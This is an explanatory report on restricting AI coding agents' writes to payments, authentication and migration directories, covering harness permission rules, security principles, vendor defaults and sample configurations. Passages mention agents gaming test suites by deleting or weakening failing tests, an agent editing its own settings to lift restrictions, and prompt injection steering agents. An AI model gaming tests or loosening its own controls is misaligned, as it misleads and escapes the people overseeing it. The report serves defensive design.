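# Path-based write restrictions for AI coding agents: read-only defaults for payments, authentication and migrations

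## What a path-based write restriction is

A path-based write restriction is a setting that stops an AI coding agent from changing files in chosen parts of a code repository but still lets it read them. A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository, edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a task. Teams often restrict a few directories, usually those containing payment code, authentication code (logins and access rights) and database migrations, which are scripts that change a database's structure or contents. People can still edit those files, and the agent can still propose changes for a person to apply.

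### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a repository, it needs a harness, the software that carries out its requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's task and standing instructions. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list the files in this directory". The harness executes the call, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again, until the model replies without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls, and the main product is often the edited code on the machine rather than the final message.

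Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives an ordinary example of what the company's coding agent does. If told to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

The harness is a natural place to check the model's requests because they pass through it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and divides each harness into seven subsystems, one of which controls what runs, what needs a human's consent and what is refused. This subsystem varies widely between agents. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of about 100 lines, it only limits cost and the number of steps. Codex combines policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and operating-system limits. A team can therefore write a path rule only if the harness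 supports one.

An agent can continue its task after a refusal. *YUL* (2026), a paper on software supply chains and coding agents, explains that when a check blocks a call, the model receives the check's message instead of a result and can try again with a corrected call.

### Reading, writing and running

For example, a small online shop might have a repository where `payments/` charges customers' cards, `auth/` logs customers in and controls what each can see, and `db/migrations/` holds the migrations. The payment code uses `lib/money.py` for price arithmetic and rounding. `config/` holds settings and `web/` holds the screens. Someone asks the agent to let customers pay with a saved card. This requires a new database column to store each customer's card, a change to the charging code to use that card, and a new screen where the customer picks it.

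The agent first reads `payments/` to learn how charging works and `auth/` to learn how the shop identifies the logged-in customer. OpenAI's *Permissions*, the documentation of access settings for Codex, defines read access as the ability to read files and list directories without creating, modifying, renaming or deleting anything there. Writing covers all four of those actions, so creating a migration file counts as a write even if no existing file changes.

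Running means starting a program, such as the test suite or the tool that executes migrations, and its effects can be harder to undo than a file edit. Claude Code saves a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse a bad edit, but Anthropic warns that these snapshots don't cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. The agent can write the saved-card migration without changing the database, because the column is added only when somebody runs the script.

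Running a program can also involve writing, since the program may change files itself. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont explains that the agent can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through the commands it runs, and cautions that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other.

### Path rules and their three outcomes

A path rule allows or blocks an agent's write to a file based on the file's location, not the content of the edit. If `payments/` is read-only, the rule blocks both a typo correction in a comment and a change that doubles every charge.

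A rule can have one of three outcomes: "allow" means that the harness makes the edit without asking, "ask" means that it waits for a human to approve or reject the edit, and "deny" means that it refuses. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If the shop denies edits to all of `payments/` and then allows edits to `payments/README.md`, the harness still refuses to edit the README.

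A protected path is a file or directory that the agent may read but not change on its own. Both "ask" and "deny" rules protect a path, and a read-only default is a standing rule of either kind. Under "ask", the harness makes the edit once a human approves it. Under "deny", the agent can only propose the edit in writing, and a human, or a job that a human controls, applies it. In this report, "propose-then-apply" means this second workflow.

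Without a path rule, the agent's mode determines whether a person sees an edit before it is made. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in Auto mode. Anthropic says users get few questions in this mode because a classifier checks most of the agent's actions and blocks those that look risky. A path rule for `payments/` determines how edits to that directory are handled, rather than leaving the decision to the classifier.

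Teams also write prohibitions in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells the agent how to behave. A prohibition there may have the same wording as a rule in the settings, but it works differently. Anthropic states that Claude Code, the harness, enforces permission rules and the model does not. Instructions influence what the model attempts but do not change what the harness permits.

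### Denylists and allowlists

The shop can write its restriction as a denylist or an allowlist. A denylist names the paths the agent may not write to, here `payments/**`, `auth/**` and `db/migrations/**`, and leaves everything else open. These are glob patterns, in which the asterisks stand for everything underneath. An allowlist names the only paths the agent may write to, perhaps just `web/**`, and closes the rest. The table shows how each list affects the edits that the saved-card job needs and two more that an agent might make along the way.

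| Edit | Location | Denylist | Allowlist of `web/**` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a migration for the card column | `db/migrations/` | Stopped | Stopped |
| Let the charging code use a saved card | `payments/` | Stopped | Stopped |
| Build the new screen | `web/` | Goes through | Goes through |
| Switch the feature on in the settings | `config/` | Goes through | Stopped |
| Change how amounts are rounded | `lib/money.py` | Goes through | Stopped |

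Either way, the restriction blocks two of the three edits the job requires. The screen is useless on its own because it would offer customers a saved card that the database has nowhere to store. The agent only needed to read `auth/`.

The allowlist and the denylist differ on `config/`, `lib/money.py` and any path that nobody thought about. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a reason to prefer the allowlist in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to start from no access and then state the conditions for granting it. Their argument depends on how mistakes are discovered. Suppose the shop adds a `refunds/` directory and nobody updates the list. The allowlist blocks the agent from writing there, so the first person to give it a refunds task discovers the omission, whereas the denylist lets the agent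 write there and nothing in normal use reveals the omission.

The shop's denylist allows writes to any unlisted path, so by that standard it is not a fail-safe default, despite the phrase "read-only default".

Allowlists seem to fit narrow jobs best. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) sorts agents into tiers. Agents in the "scribe" tier, which scan code or write documentation, may write only within declared paths and may not run shell commands. A configuration error halts installation, so a misconfigured agent never starts. The path check applies only to this tier, not to agents for general coding work. General coding jobs can require edits almost anywhere in a repository, so an allowlist that covered them all would include nearly the whole repository.

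### Least privilege and integrity

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. They saw its main benefit as limiting the damage from an accident or error. This suits coding agents, since an agent with no bad intent can still get a charge wrong. OpenAI describes its permission profiles for Codex as least-privilege boundaries.

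The shop's denylist does not quite follow from least privilege, though. The saved-card job requires writes in `payments/` and `db/migrations/`. Under a strict reading of the principle, the agent could write to those two directories for the length of the job, but not to `auth/` or `lib/money.py`. The denylist instead blocks the two directories the job needs and leaves `lib/money.py` writable.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, trace this mismatch to the nature of agents. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare its permissions in advance. Nobody knows which privileges an agent needs until a user describes the task. For example, a browser agent told to comment on one issue in a project tracker needs write access to a single comment box, but the user's next request may require something else.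 A fixed list of protected paths is a rough substitute for a policy that would have to change with every task. That doesn't necessarily make the list a bad design. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, and thought that a design that breaks one deserves careful review.

A second idea from the same decade comes closer to what a read-only directory does. Work on military computer security had mostly dealt with who may read a secret. Kenneth Biba's MITRE report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) covers who may alter information, and sets out what people now call the Biba model. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs use it, so everyone should be able to read it, but logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single secrecy level cannot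 express both needs. Biba gave each file and each running program a separate integrity level, which for a file reflects the damage that improper changes could do.

Of the policies in the report, the "ring policy" is the closest match to a read-only directory. Each program s has an integrity level i(s), and each file o has an integrity level i(o). The program may read any file but may modify o only if i(o) ≤ i(s). If the shop's three sensitive directories have a high level, and `web/` and the agent have a low one, this rule is equivalent to the shop's denylist. The agent can read everything and write to `web/`, but it cannot write to the three sensitive directories.

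Biba's policy also limits which programs a program may call. Program s may call program t only if t's integrity level is no higher than its own, i(t) ≤ i(s), so a low-integrity agent could not have a high-integrity service act for it. A path rule restricts only which files the agent may write, so it does not stop the agent from running the migration tool.

The report also identifies a weakness in the ring policy. If an important program uses a library routine with weaker protection than its own, sabotaging the routine can make the program misbehave. Biba's example was a route-planning routine, and the shop's payment code depends on `lib/money.py` in the same way. His "strict integrity policy" prevents this by forbidding a program to read anything below its own level. As a result, many files either become unreadable to programs that need them or must be given the higher protection too. Biba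 was chiefly concerned with deliberate sabotage, but a mistaken edit to the routine can cause the same problem.

### The argument for read-only defaults

Many teams have concluded that coding agents should have read-only access by default to payments, authentication and migrations. The argument for this has six premises.

1. Mistakes in this code cost more than mistakes elsewhere, and they surface later. A broken screen in `web/` is visible at a glance, while a charge that is a cent out can go on for weeks.
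2. A list of paths picks that code out. For the shop, this requires that whatever determines a charge sits under `payments/`, and the rounding in `lib/money.py` does not.
3. Stopping edits to files stops the harm. A migration does its damage when it runs, so this premise needs a link between controlling the text of the script and controlling its execution.
4. The rule binds the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder asked for a check on every access to every object. A prohibition that exists only in the model's training offers less: as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, it holds with some probability, which shifts with the input and the context.
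5. The human who applies a change catches what the agent got wrong. The reasoning resembles that behind a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys, so that no single accident or deception is enough. It depends on the second key-holder looking. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, treats a prompt that the user approves without reading as a fault in the configuration.
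6. The harm avoided exceeds the work lost.

Each of these premises can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and their effects multiply. Let H be the harm that agents' mistakes in sensitive code would do with no restriction in place. Let a be the share of that harm that arises in the listed paths, b the share of that which depends on an edit to a file there, c the share of those edits that the rule stops, and d the share of the stopped mistakes that the human then catches. The harm avoided is H × a × b × c × d. If each share were four-fifths, to take an illustrative figure, the restriction would remove about 41 percent of the harm. If any one share were close to zero, it would remove almost none. The sixth premise concerns how the harm avoided compares with the work lost. The shop loses some work on every task that touches the three directories, including tasks the agent would have got right.

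## Why payments, authentication and migrations are singled out

The first premise is that mistakes in payments, authentication and migrations do more damage and are found later. It rests on three criteria: how large the loss is, how hard it is to undo, and how likely ordinary tests are to miss the mistake.

### The criteria applied to four mistakes

An agent that edits `payments/` can cause the shop to charge a customer twice. Suppose the shop's card processor charges a customer $40 but its reply never arrives, so the shop's code tries again. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that the shop attaches to a payment so that the processor ignores repeats. If the agent's code creates a new key for every attempt, the processor treats the retry as a second purchase. A test will miss this bug if its simulated processor always replies immediately. A refund returns the $40, but it doesn't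 cover any overdraft fee or the time staff spend on complaints.

An agent might also rewrite the check in `auth/` that decides who may use a saved card. If the new version confirms that the visitor is logged in but not that they own the card, any customer can pay with anyone's card. A test in which a customer pays with their own card would still pass. Only a test that tries to use another customer's card and expects a refusal would fail. The shop can fix the check in minutes, but the fix doesn't undo what strangers bought or saw in the meantime.

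Among the examples here, a dropped database column is the hardest to undo. Suppose someone asks an agent to remove unused columns. It finds no code in the repository that reads `billing_address`, so it writes a migration that drops the column. However, the accountant's software, which is outside the repository, reads that column every quarter. The tests use a fresh database with a few invented customers, and they all pass. Running the migration on the live database deletes the addresses. Reversing it recreates the column without the data, and a backup contains only the addresses that existed when it was made.

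The undo features of coding tools don't help much here. Claude Code's snapshots and the checkpoints in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, don't cover databases. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* refers users to the database's own recovery controls.

Few ordinary tests check how a page looks, so they often miss styling mistakes in `web/`, as they often miss mistakes in payments, authentication and migrations. Unlike those mistakes, a styling mistake can be seen by the first person to open the page, and restoring the old file repairs it completely. It can still cost money, since a style change that hides the "Pay" button would stop sales until someone noticed.

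The criteria therefore work best when combined into an estimate of expected loss. Let p be the chance that a change contains a given mistake, m the chance that tests and review miss it, r the loss per day while it is live, t the number of days until someone notices, and k the loss that remains after the fix. The expected loss from that mistake is then p × m × (r × t + k) per change.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the shop has 1,000 orders a day, double-charges one in 500, and spends $15 on each case, or $30 a day. If the mistake lasts 30 days and drives away customers worth another $300, it costs $1,200. A misaligned button that lasts one day costs $40 in lost sales. If tests and review are equally likely to miss either mistake, letting the agent edit the charging code is safer only if it makes the charging mistake less than a thirtieth as often as the styling mistake.

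The premise is weaker for whole directories, because the same calculation ranks individual changes, and those within one directory can differ widely in risk. A new file in `db/migrations/` might add a column for saved cards, which destroys nothing, or drop a column, which can destroy years of records. Correcting a comment in `payments/` has an expected harm of about zero. The premise holds for the worst changes in each directory and perhaps for the average one. That may be enough to justify a default, but it doesn't justify treating every edit there as dangerous.

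### Tests that the agent writes itself

Errors are more likely to go unnoticed when the agent writes both the code and its tests. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, warns that agents sometimes get a test suite to pass by deleting failing tests, weakening what they check, replacing the code under test with a stand-in, or writing tests that expect the faulty behavior. OWASP says that tests written by the same agent as the code provide no independent assurance.

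If an agent treats being logged in as the whole requirement for the login check, it will write a test of only that. The test is useless even without any dishonesty, because the same misunderstanding produced both the code and the test. OWASP recommends writing the security-critical tests for authentication, authorization, input validation and cryptography by hand, and adding cases that the AI did not generate, including expired tokens, boundary conditions and simultaneous requests. A test of simultaneous or repeated requests might catch the double charge, and a test that simulates an intruder might catch the login mistake.

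This advice suggests an alternative to a read-only directory. If mistakes in `auth/` are serious because the tests are poor, the shop could make the tests read-only and let the agent edit the code. That would only help with mistakes that someone had thought to test for. The tests would still miss the dropped column, because the software that needed it was outside the repository.

### Ranking actions instead of directories

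A competing approach classifies an agent's actions regardless of which files they affect. *The Coding Agent Autonomy Curve*, a personal blog post on tianpan.co, ranks actions in seven tiers by how much damage they can do and how easily people can reverse them. Reading a file is tier 0. Editing a file on a branch, a separate copy of the code that others don't yet use, is tier 2. Merging into the main code is tier 4. Running a database migration in production and releasing a new version to customers are both tier 5.

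Edits to `payments/` and to a style sheet are both tier 2 on this scale. Neither can hurt a customer until someone merges and releases it. Writing the migration that drops `billing_address` is also tier 2, but running it is tier 5. The post recommends a light check on branch edits and reserves the strictest approval for production, where the agent prepares the action and a human triggers it.

The blog post gives no measurements, but its reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it limits what the first premise can establish. A mistake in `payments/` does harm only once the code is live. A path rule applies much earlier, on the assumption that some mistakes will pass every later check. That is plausible for the double charge and the login check, because both survive ordinary tests and neither is obvious to a reader. For a migration, a strict check just before it runs could be as effective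 as a rule against writing it.

### Who recommends such lists, and how common they are

Security guidance supports extra protection for some files, but rarely names these three directories. OWASP advises teams to limit the agent's file access where the tool allows it and to assign specific reviewers to sensitive files. Its examples of sensitive files are CI configuration (the instructions for automatically testing and releasing code), Dockerfiles, deployment scripts, and the rules files that steer agents. It asks for extra scrutiny of anything that runs automatically during a build, installation, test or deployment. OWASP mentions authentication in its advice on tests. It also says that a coding agent does not need access to payment tools, meaning services the agent could call, not the source code that charges customers.

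Other published advice has a similar emphasis. The starter configuration in UT Austin's course slides denies administrator commands, forced overwrites of shared Git history, and reads of secret keys, but otherwise lets the agent edit files without asking, so it would not protect a payments directory. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* recommends requiring explicit approval for edits to files that contain secrets or sensitive configuration. Docker's *Workspace trust*, which covers agents running in isolated environments, tells users to review everything the agent changed, in any directory, as they would a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

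Teams' own instructions are easier to study because many teams publish their instruction files. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai et al., 2025) found security instructions in 8.7 percent of Claude Code instruction files, and *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai et al., 2025) found them in 14.8 percent of 2,303 files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam et al., 2026) examined 3,387 files from 1,000 repositories and found security content in 29.9 percent on average across four file formats, from 21.5 percent of Cursor rules to 36.3 percent of AGENTS.md files.

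These percentages don't establish a clear trend because the studies sampled different repositories and formats, and Shanto and colleagues drew theirs from projects where agents had already submitted pull requests. Their edit histories are better evidence of growing interest, since developers added headings about security 116 times and removed them 18 times.

Security sections may also be the wrong place to look, because a rule such as "do not edit `payments/`" could just as well appear under general prohibitions. Shanto and colleagues found do-and-don't rules in 81.2 percent of files on average. None of these studies counted how many prohibitions protect a directory, let alone one for payments, authentication or migrations.

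Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, comes closer by sorting individual rules. From 481 public CLAUDE.md files, Yan extracted 4,661 candidate sentences, and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. The largest groups were:

| Subject of the rule | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| Authorization and approval | 290 |
| Destructive commands | 248 |
| Secrets and credentials | 140 |
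| Personal data | 54 |
| Network access | 34 |
| Other | 104 |

"Authorization" here mostly concerns what the agent or a program may do, including rules such as leaving merges to the user. It doesn't include rules about editing login code. The grouping is also rough, since a human reviewer and the model agreed in only 57 percent of cases after weighting.

Some of the rules do protect money, but in a way that a list of directories can't express. In one, the developer tells the agent that the backend "reads but never writes `portfolio.locked_amount`". This protects a value, wherever the code that changes it is. It suggests that some developers who worry about financial mistakes think in terms of what the code does, and that counting protected directories would miss some of their precautions.

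Yan's sample leans heavily towards new and little-known projects. Fifty-eight percent of the repositories had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and 93 percent of the security rules came from repositories created in 2025 or 2026. A bank's private repository might look quite different. This research doesn't measure how common the three-directory list is among companies that handle real payments.

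### What vendors protect by default

Coding tools come with their own default lists of protected files. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents as automated jobs on GitHub, has the most extensive list. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, it protects dependency manifests (files that specify which outside packages a program installs), agent instruction files, CI configuration, and CODEOWNERS, which assigns reviewers to parts of a repository. It also protects the main README and any top-level directory whose name starts with a dot. By default, it refuses any agent pull request that changes these files or directories. A team can instead have it open an issue with instructions for a human to apply the change.

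Anthropic's *permission modes* lists protected paths for Claude Code, including `.git`, where Git keeps its records, and `.claude`, where the agent keeps its settings. The list also includes editor settings, command-line startup files, package-manager configuration and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. The agent's mode determines what happens when it tries to write to one of these paths, and an ordinary allow rule in the settings can't approve the write in advance. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists only `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` for Codex. These stay read-only in the default sandbox, even though the agent can write to the rest of the project.

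VS Code introduced its version in September 2025. According to Microsoft's release notes, *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent now needs confirmation to edit common system folders, files whose names start with a dot, and files outside the project. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes similar defaults for the data company's desktop coding agent, which also cover `package.json` and other build and project files.

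| Tool | Protected by default | Payments, authentication or migrations? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Dependency manifests, CI configuration, agent instructions, CODEOWNERS, main documentation, top-level dot-directories | No |
| Claude Code | `.git`, `.claude`, and configuration for editors, Git hooks, command lines and package managers | No |
| Codex | `.git`, `.agents`, `.codex` | No |
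| VS Code | System folders, dotfiles, files outside the project | No |
| Snowflake's agent | `.git`, VS Code settings, `.env`, build and project files | No |

None of the five lists includes payments, authentication or migrations. On the saved-card job, an agent could edit the charging code and write the migration without triggering any of these protections. If the job also required a new package from the card processor, GitHub's default would stop the pull request, but only because `package.json` had changed. Even without that stop, people can still review the charging code, because an agent on GitHub's system can only propose a pull request.

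The vendors mostly protect files that govern the agent or that run code automatically. GitHub cites the risk of supply-chain attacks, in which an agent alters dependencies, CI pipelines or agent instructions, either inadvertently or through prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, such as a bug report, and the model treats it as an instruction. Microsoft was concerned about configuration changes that could have immediate side effects on the user's machine. OWASP adds that one bad edit to a rules file can affect every later session.

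The agent's own configuration files also do badly on the three criteria. A change to the agent's settings could remove every other restriction. Restoring the file is easy, but it doesn't reverse what the agent did while the restriction was missing, and a shop's test suite would not normally check the agent's configuration. Arguably these files deserve protection first, because a rule that makes `payments/` read-only does little if the agent can edit the file that contains the rule.

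A list that protects business-critical code has a different aim, which is mainly to guard against an agent that follows a legitimate request and gets the charge wrong. The vendors don't explain why they leave this code out, but the most likely reason is that they can't know where it is. `.git` has the same name in every project, while payment code may be in `payments/`, `billing/` or `checkout/`, depending on the company. That explanation is weaker for migrations, which popular web frameworks keep in predictable places: Ruby on Rails uses `db/migrate` and Django a `migrations` folder. For migrations, the bigger reason is probably that a restriction would interrupt users too often. Adding a column is routine, and a default that stopped it would annoy many users whose projects have no customers yet.

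The absence of these directories from vendors' defaults is weak evidence against protecting them, because vendors choose defaults for everyone and leave the rest to the team. Anthropic lets a team store its permission rules in the repository so that every developer gets them, and VS Code accepts additional file patterns. The team has to decide for itself that a mistake in `payments/` is expensive, because the vendor doesn't know what that directory does.

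### If agents make few mistakes

One objection to these restrictions is that current models write charging code, login checks and migrations as well as many engineers do, and can audit them too. If so, a rule that hands the work to a human may result in worse code.

Claude Code's Auto mode already uses a model for some of this checking, and VS Code can ask a second model to criticize the first one's code. Anthropic says that Auto mode does not replace review for sensitive operations. OWASP goes further and tells teams never to skip code review on the grounds that the AI is usually right, and never to accept an AI's approval in place of a human's.

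OWASP's rule is a sensible precaution for a team with no data, but it doesn't settle the objection. The cheat sheet gives no error rates for agents or human reviewers, and neither do the instruction-file studies or the vendors' documentation. Settling it would require a study in which agents and engineers complete the same payment, login and migration tasks. Their solutions would go through the ordinary tests, then a second set designed to expose repeated charges, access by the wrong users and lost data. The share that passed the first set but failed the second would show how often the ordinary tests miss such mistakes. Having people review the same solutions would show whether handing the change to a person helps.

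Even without those numbers, we can see that if agents improve, a mistake such as a double charge will be just as expensive, but there will be less total harm to prevent. In the earlier example, suppose 2 percent of agent changes to the charging code contained the $1,200 mistake and half of those got past the tests. The expected cost would be $12 per change, so a review that took $5 of an engineer's time and caught most of these mistakes would be worth having. If only 0.2 percent contained the mistake, the expected cost would be $1.20, and even a perfect review would cost more than it saved.

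If losing the dropped column cost the shop $100,000, the same 0.2 percent error rate and one-in-two chance of a miss would give an expected cost of $100 per change. The error rate would have to fall another twentyfold before the $5 review stopped paying for itself. The *Autonomy Curve* post points out that approvals have a small, predictable cost, while accidents are rare but occasionally enormously expensive. A small shop might therefore reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid an accident that would close it.

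A higher volume of changes also weakens the objection. If an agent makes half as many mistakes per change but the team merges three times as many changes, the number of mistakes rises by half. The blog post recommends that an agent not be able to make changes faster than the team can reverse them, a limit that applies whatever the error rate.

The objection is strongest against restricting only agents, because an engineer can also drop the wrong column and lose customers' addresses. If agents and engineers make mistakes at similar rates, the severity of those mistakes is a reason to require an independent check on everyone's changes, which CODEOWNERS can already do. Restricting only agents has to be justified by some other difference between them and engineers, such as the volume of their changes, their exposure to prompt injection, or a tendency to write tests that share their own misunderstandings.

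As agents improve, then, the premise increasingly supports a narrow rule rather than a blanket one over all three directories. Most of a double charge can be refunded, so better code and tests could eventually make a read-only `payments/` hard to justify on cost grounds. Migrations that delete data and changes to who can see whose information would justify restrictions for longer.

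## How path rules are written and matched

The second premise, that a list of paths picks out the sensitive code, depends partly on how the shop writes the rules protecting `payments/`, `auth/` and `db/migrations/` in a configuration file. Coding tools interpret similar-looking patterns differently, and several kinds of mistake produce no error message.

### From a file path to a match

When an agent asks to edit `payments/gateways/card.py`, the harness compares that path with the pattern in each rule. The comparison needs a starting point, or anchor, because `payments/` could be a directory at the top of the repository, in the developer's home directory or somewhere else. In Claude Code, the first characters of the pattern set the anchor, as Anthropic explains:

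| Pattern | Anchor |
|---|---|
| `//srv/shop/payments/**` | The root of the disk |
| `~/shop/payments/**` | The user's home directory |
| `/payments/**` | A directory that depends on which settings file holds the rule |
| `payments/**` | The current directory |

In the settings file that the shop's developers share through the repository, `/payments/**` matches everything in the `payments` folder of the session's primary working directory, normally the one where the developer launched the agent. In a developer's personal settings, the same pattern refers to a `payments` folder inside `~/.claude`, which probably doesn't exist. The single slash is easy to misread because on most systems `/payments` means a directory at the root of the disk.

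Path rules use asterisks as wildcards. One asterisk matches any text within a single segment of the path (the part between two slashes), while two asterisks can also match across slashes. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, `db/migrations/*.sql` covers `db/migrations/0042_saved_cards.sql` but not `db/migrations/2025/0017_refunds.sql`, and `db/migrations/**` covers both. A team that uses one asterisk by mistake won't see a problem until someone creates a subfolder.

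A bare filename matches different files in different products. Claude Code matches it at any depth, so a deny rule for `money.py` would protect `lib/money.py`. GitHub compares the full path, so the same pattern matches only a `money.py` at the top of the repository, and the shop would need `**/money.py` to cover `lib/money.py`.

In Claude Code, relative patterns start with neither a slash nor a tilde. If a relative pattern names a single directory, as `payments/**` does, a deny or ask rule matches a directory of that name at any depth below the current one, while an allow rule matches only a directory directly inside the current one. A deny rule for `payments/**` would also lock `web/payments/`, where the shop might keep the screen for choosing a saved card. The pattern `db/migrations/**` names two directories, so every kind of rule matches it only directly inside the current directory. If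 the shop later added a loyalty scheme with its own `loyalty/db/migrations/`, that folder would stay writable.

A rule that covers a directory also covers new files in it, because the harness checks the requested path and not whether a file exists there. Claude Code's Edit rules also apply to the tool that creates files, so a deny rule for `payments/` stops the agent from adding `payments/refunds.py`. But if an engineer renames `payments/` to `billing/`, the rule still refers to `payments/` and no longer protects the charging code.

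A symbolic link is a directory entry that points to a file or folder elsewhere, so a single file can have two paths. Suppose `web/receipts` is a link to `payments/receipts`. Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file's real location. An allow rule applies only if both match. A deny rule applies if either matches, so the deny rule for `payments/` stops an edit requested through `web/receipts`. If the requested file is itself a link, the editing tools refuse the write and direct the agent to the target. A write to the target is then checked separately.

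### The shop's policy in four products

For Claude Code, the shop puts three deny rules in `.claude/settings.json` at the top of the repository:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Edit(/payments/**)",
      "Edit(/auth/**)",
      "Edit(/db/migrations/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The leading slashes keep `web/payments/` open. To have the agent ask instead, the shop would move the three lines from `deny` to `ask`.

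Codex uses a permission profile, a named set of rules for files and network access. Profiles are still in beta. In this one, `extends` starts from OpenAI's built-in `:workspace` profile, which lets the agent write throughout the project, and the last three lines make exceptions:

```toml
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
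"payments" = "read"
"auth" = "read"
"db/migrations" = "read"
```

A workspace root is a directory that Codex treats as the top of a project. The three entries apply inside every root, so if a developer adds a second repository to the session, its `payments` directory also becomes read-only. OpenAI recommends extending a built-in profile rather than writing one from scratch, because the extended profile keeps the built-in protections, such as the one for `.codex`.

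VS Code has a setting that lists file patterns with `true` for edits that need no approval and `false` for edits that do. This version adds the shop's three directories to a sample that Microsoft publishes:

```json
{
  "chat.tools.edits.autoApprove": {
    "**/*": true,
    "**/.vscode/*.json": false,
    "**/.env": false,
    "**/payments/**": false,
    "**/auth/**": false,
    "**/db/migrations/**": false
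  }
}
```

Here `false` means "ask". The setting has no value for "deny", so it can't produce the propose-then-apply workflow by itself. The opening `**/` follows Microsoft's sample and matches at any depth, so the agent will also ask before it edits `web/payments/`.

The shop keeps the sample's two lines for `.vscode` and `.env` because Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens without them. According to the 2025 release notes that introduced the setting, dotfiles need confirmation by default, but Microsoft's *AI settings reference* gives the default as an empty list.

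GitHub Agentic Workflows can't express the shop's denylist directly. Its `protected-files` setting covers GitHub's own list of sensitive files. A team can choose what happens when the agent changes one of them and can exclude files from the list, but the documented options include no way to add `payments/`. The setting that accepts a team's own paths is `allowed-files`, which is an allowlist. The shop therefore has to name everything that it wants to leave open:

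```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    allowed-files:
      - web/**
      - config/**
      - lib/**
    protected-files: fallback-to-issue
```

If the agent changes even one file outside these three directories, GitHub refuses all of its changes. The last line tells the system to open an issue instead of refusing, but it applies only to GitHub's own list, so GitHub refuses an edit to `payments/` without opening an issue.

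GitHub also has a third setting, `excluded-files`, which it intends for generated files and lock files. It removes matching files from the agent's changes before a separate job applies them, and those files skip both of the other checks. If the shop used this setting as a denylist for its three directories, no agent edit to them would reach a pull request, but the saved-card job would produce a pull request with a new screen and neither the charging code nor the migration behind it. A reviewer could easily mistake that for the agent's whole answer, whereas a refusal would tell somebody that part of the work remained.

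### Reopening a folder inside a protected one

Suppose the shop wants the agent to keep the explanations of fees and refunds in `payments/docs/` up to date. The agent should be able to edit `payments/docs/fees.md` but not `payments/charge.py`. Two rules now apply to `fees.md`, and products resolve the conflict differently.

Adding `Edit(/payments/docs/**)` to the allow rules doesn't make the documentation editable in Claude Code, because Claude Code checks deny rules first, as in the earlier example of `payments/README.md`. If an ask rule replaced the deny rule, a human would have to approve every edit to the documentation.

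Claude Code does support exceptions, using a syntax borrowed from Git's ignore files. A deny pattern that starts with an exclamation mark removes paths from the deny rules listed before it. For instance, `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every file whose name ends in `.env` except the sample. However, Anthropic specifies that such a pattern can't restore access to anything inside a directory that another rule blocks as a whole, as in the shop's case. It also can't affect a rule that starts with a slash, as the shop's rules do.

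The shop could replace the rule for `payments/` with separate rules for the Python files and for each subdirectory except `docs/`. This would work today, but any new subdirectory would be writable until someone added a rule for it. Moving the documentation to `docs/payments/` is simpler and doesn't weaken the lock. The move only works if the pattern in the deny rule starts with a slash, because the relative pattern `payments/**` would also match the files in `docs/payments/`.

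Codex handles the case with one more line in the profile, `"payments/docs" = "write"`. More specific entries override broader ones, so the agent can write to the documentation but only read the rest of `payments/`. On Linux and Windows, some weaker versions of the sandbox can't enforce every combination of readable and writable folders. OpenAI says that Codex then refuses the policy, so a developer would find out about the problem at once.

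Microsoft's documentation doesn't give an order of precedence for VS Code's edit rules, but its sample narrows the possibilities. The sample begins with `"**/*": true`, which matches every file, and then sets two patterns to `false`. Microsoft says this automatically approves edits to all files except those matching the two patterns. That rules out "the first match wins" and "`true` beats `false`", either of which would approve every edit. Three orders are still possible: the last match wins, the most specific match wins, or `false` beats `true`.

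There is evidence for two of these. Microsoft says that `false` takes precedence over `true` for terminal commands, which have a separate list in VS Code. Snowflake says that the last matching pattern takes precedence for file edits in its own coding agent, whose default patterns resemble VS Code's. Snowflake's rule probably applies to file edits in VS Code too, because it concerns the same kind of list, but the statement comes from Snowflake rather than Microsoft.

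The shop can write its exception without knowing which order applies. If it puts `"**/payments/docs/**": true` on the last line, the agent can edit the documentation without asking under either of the first two orders. If `false` overrides `true`, the agent asks before each edit, which is inconvenient but doesn't expose anything.

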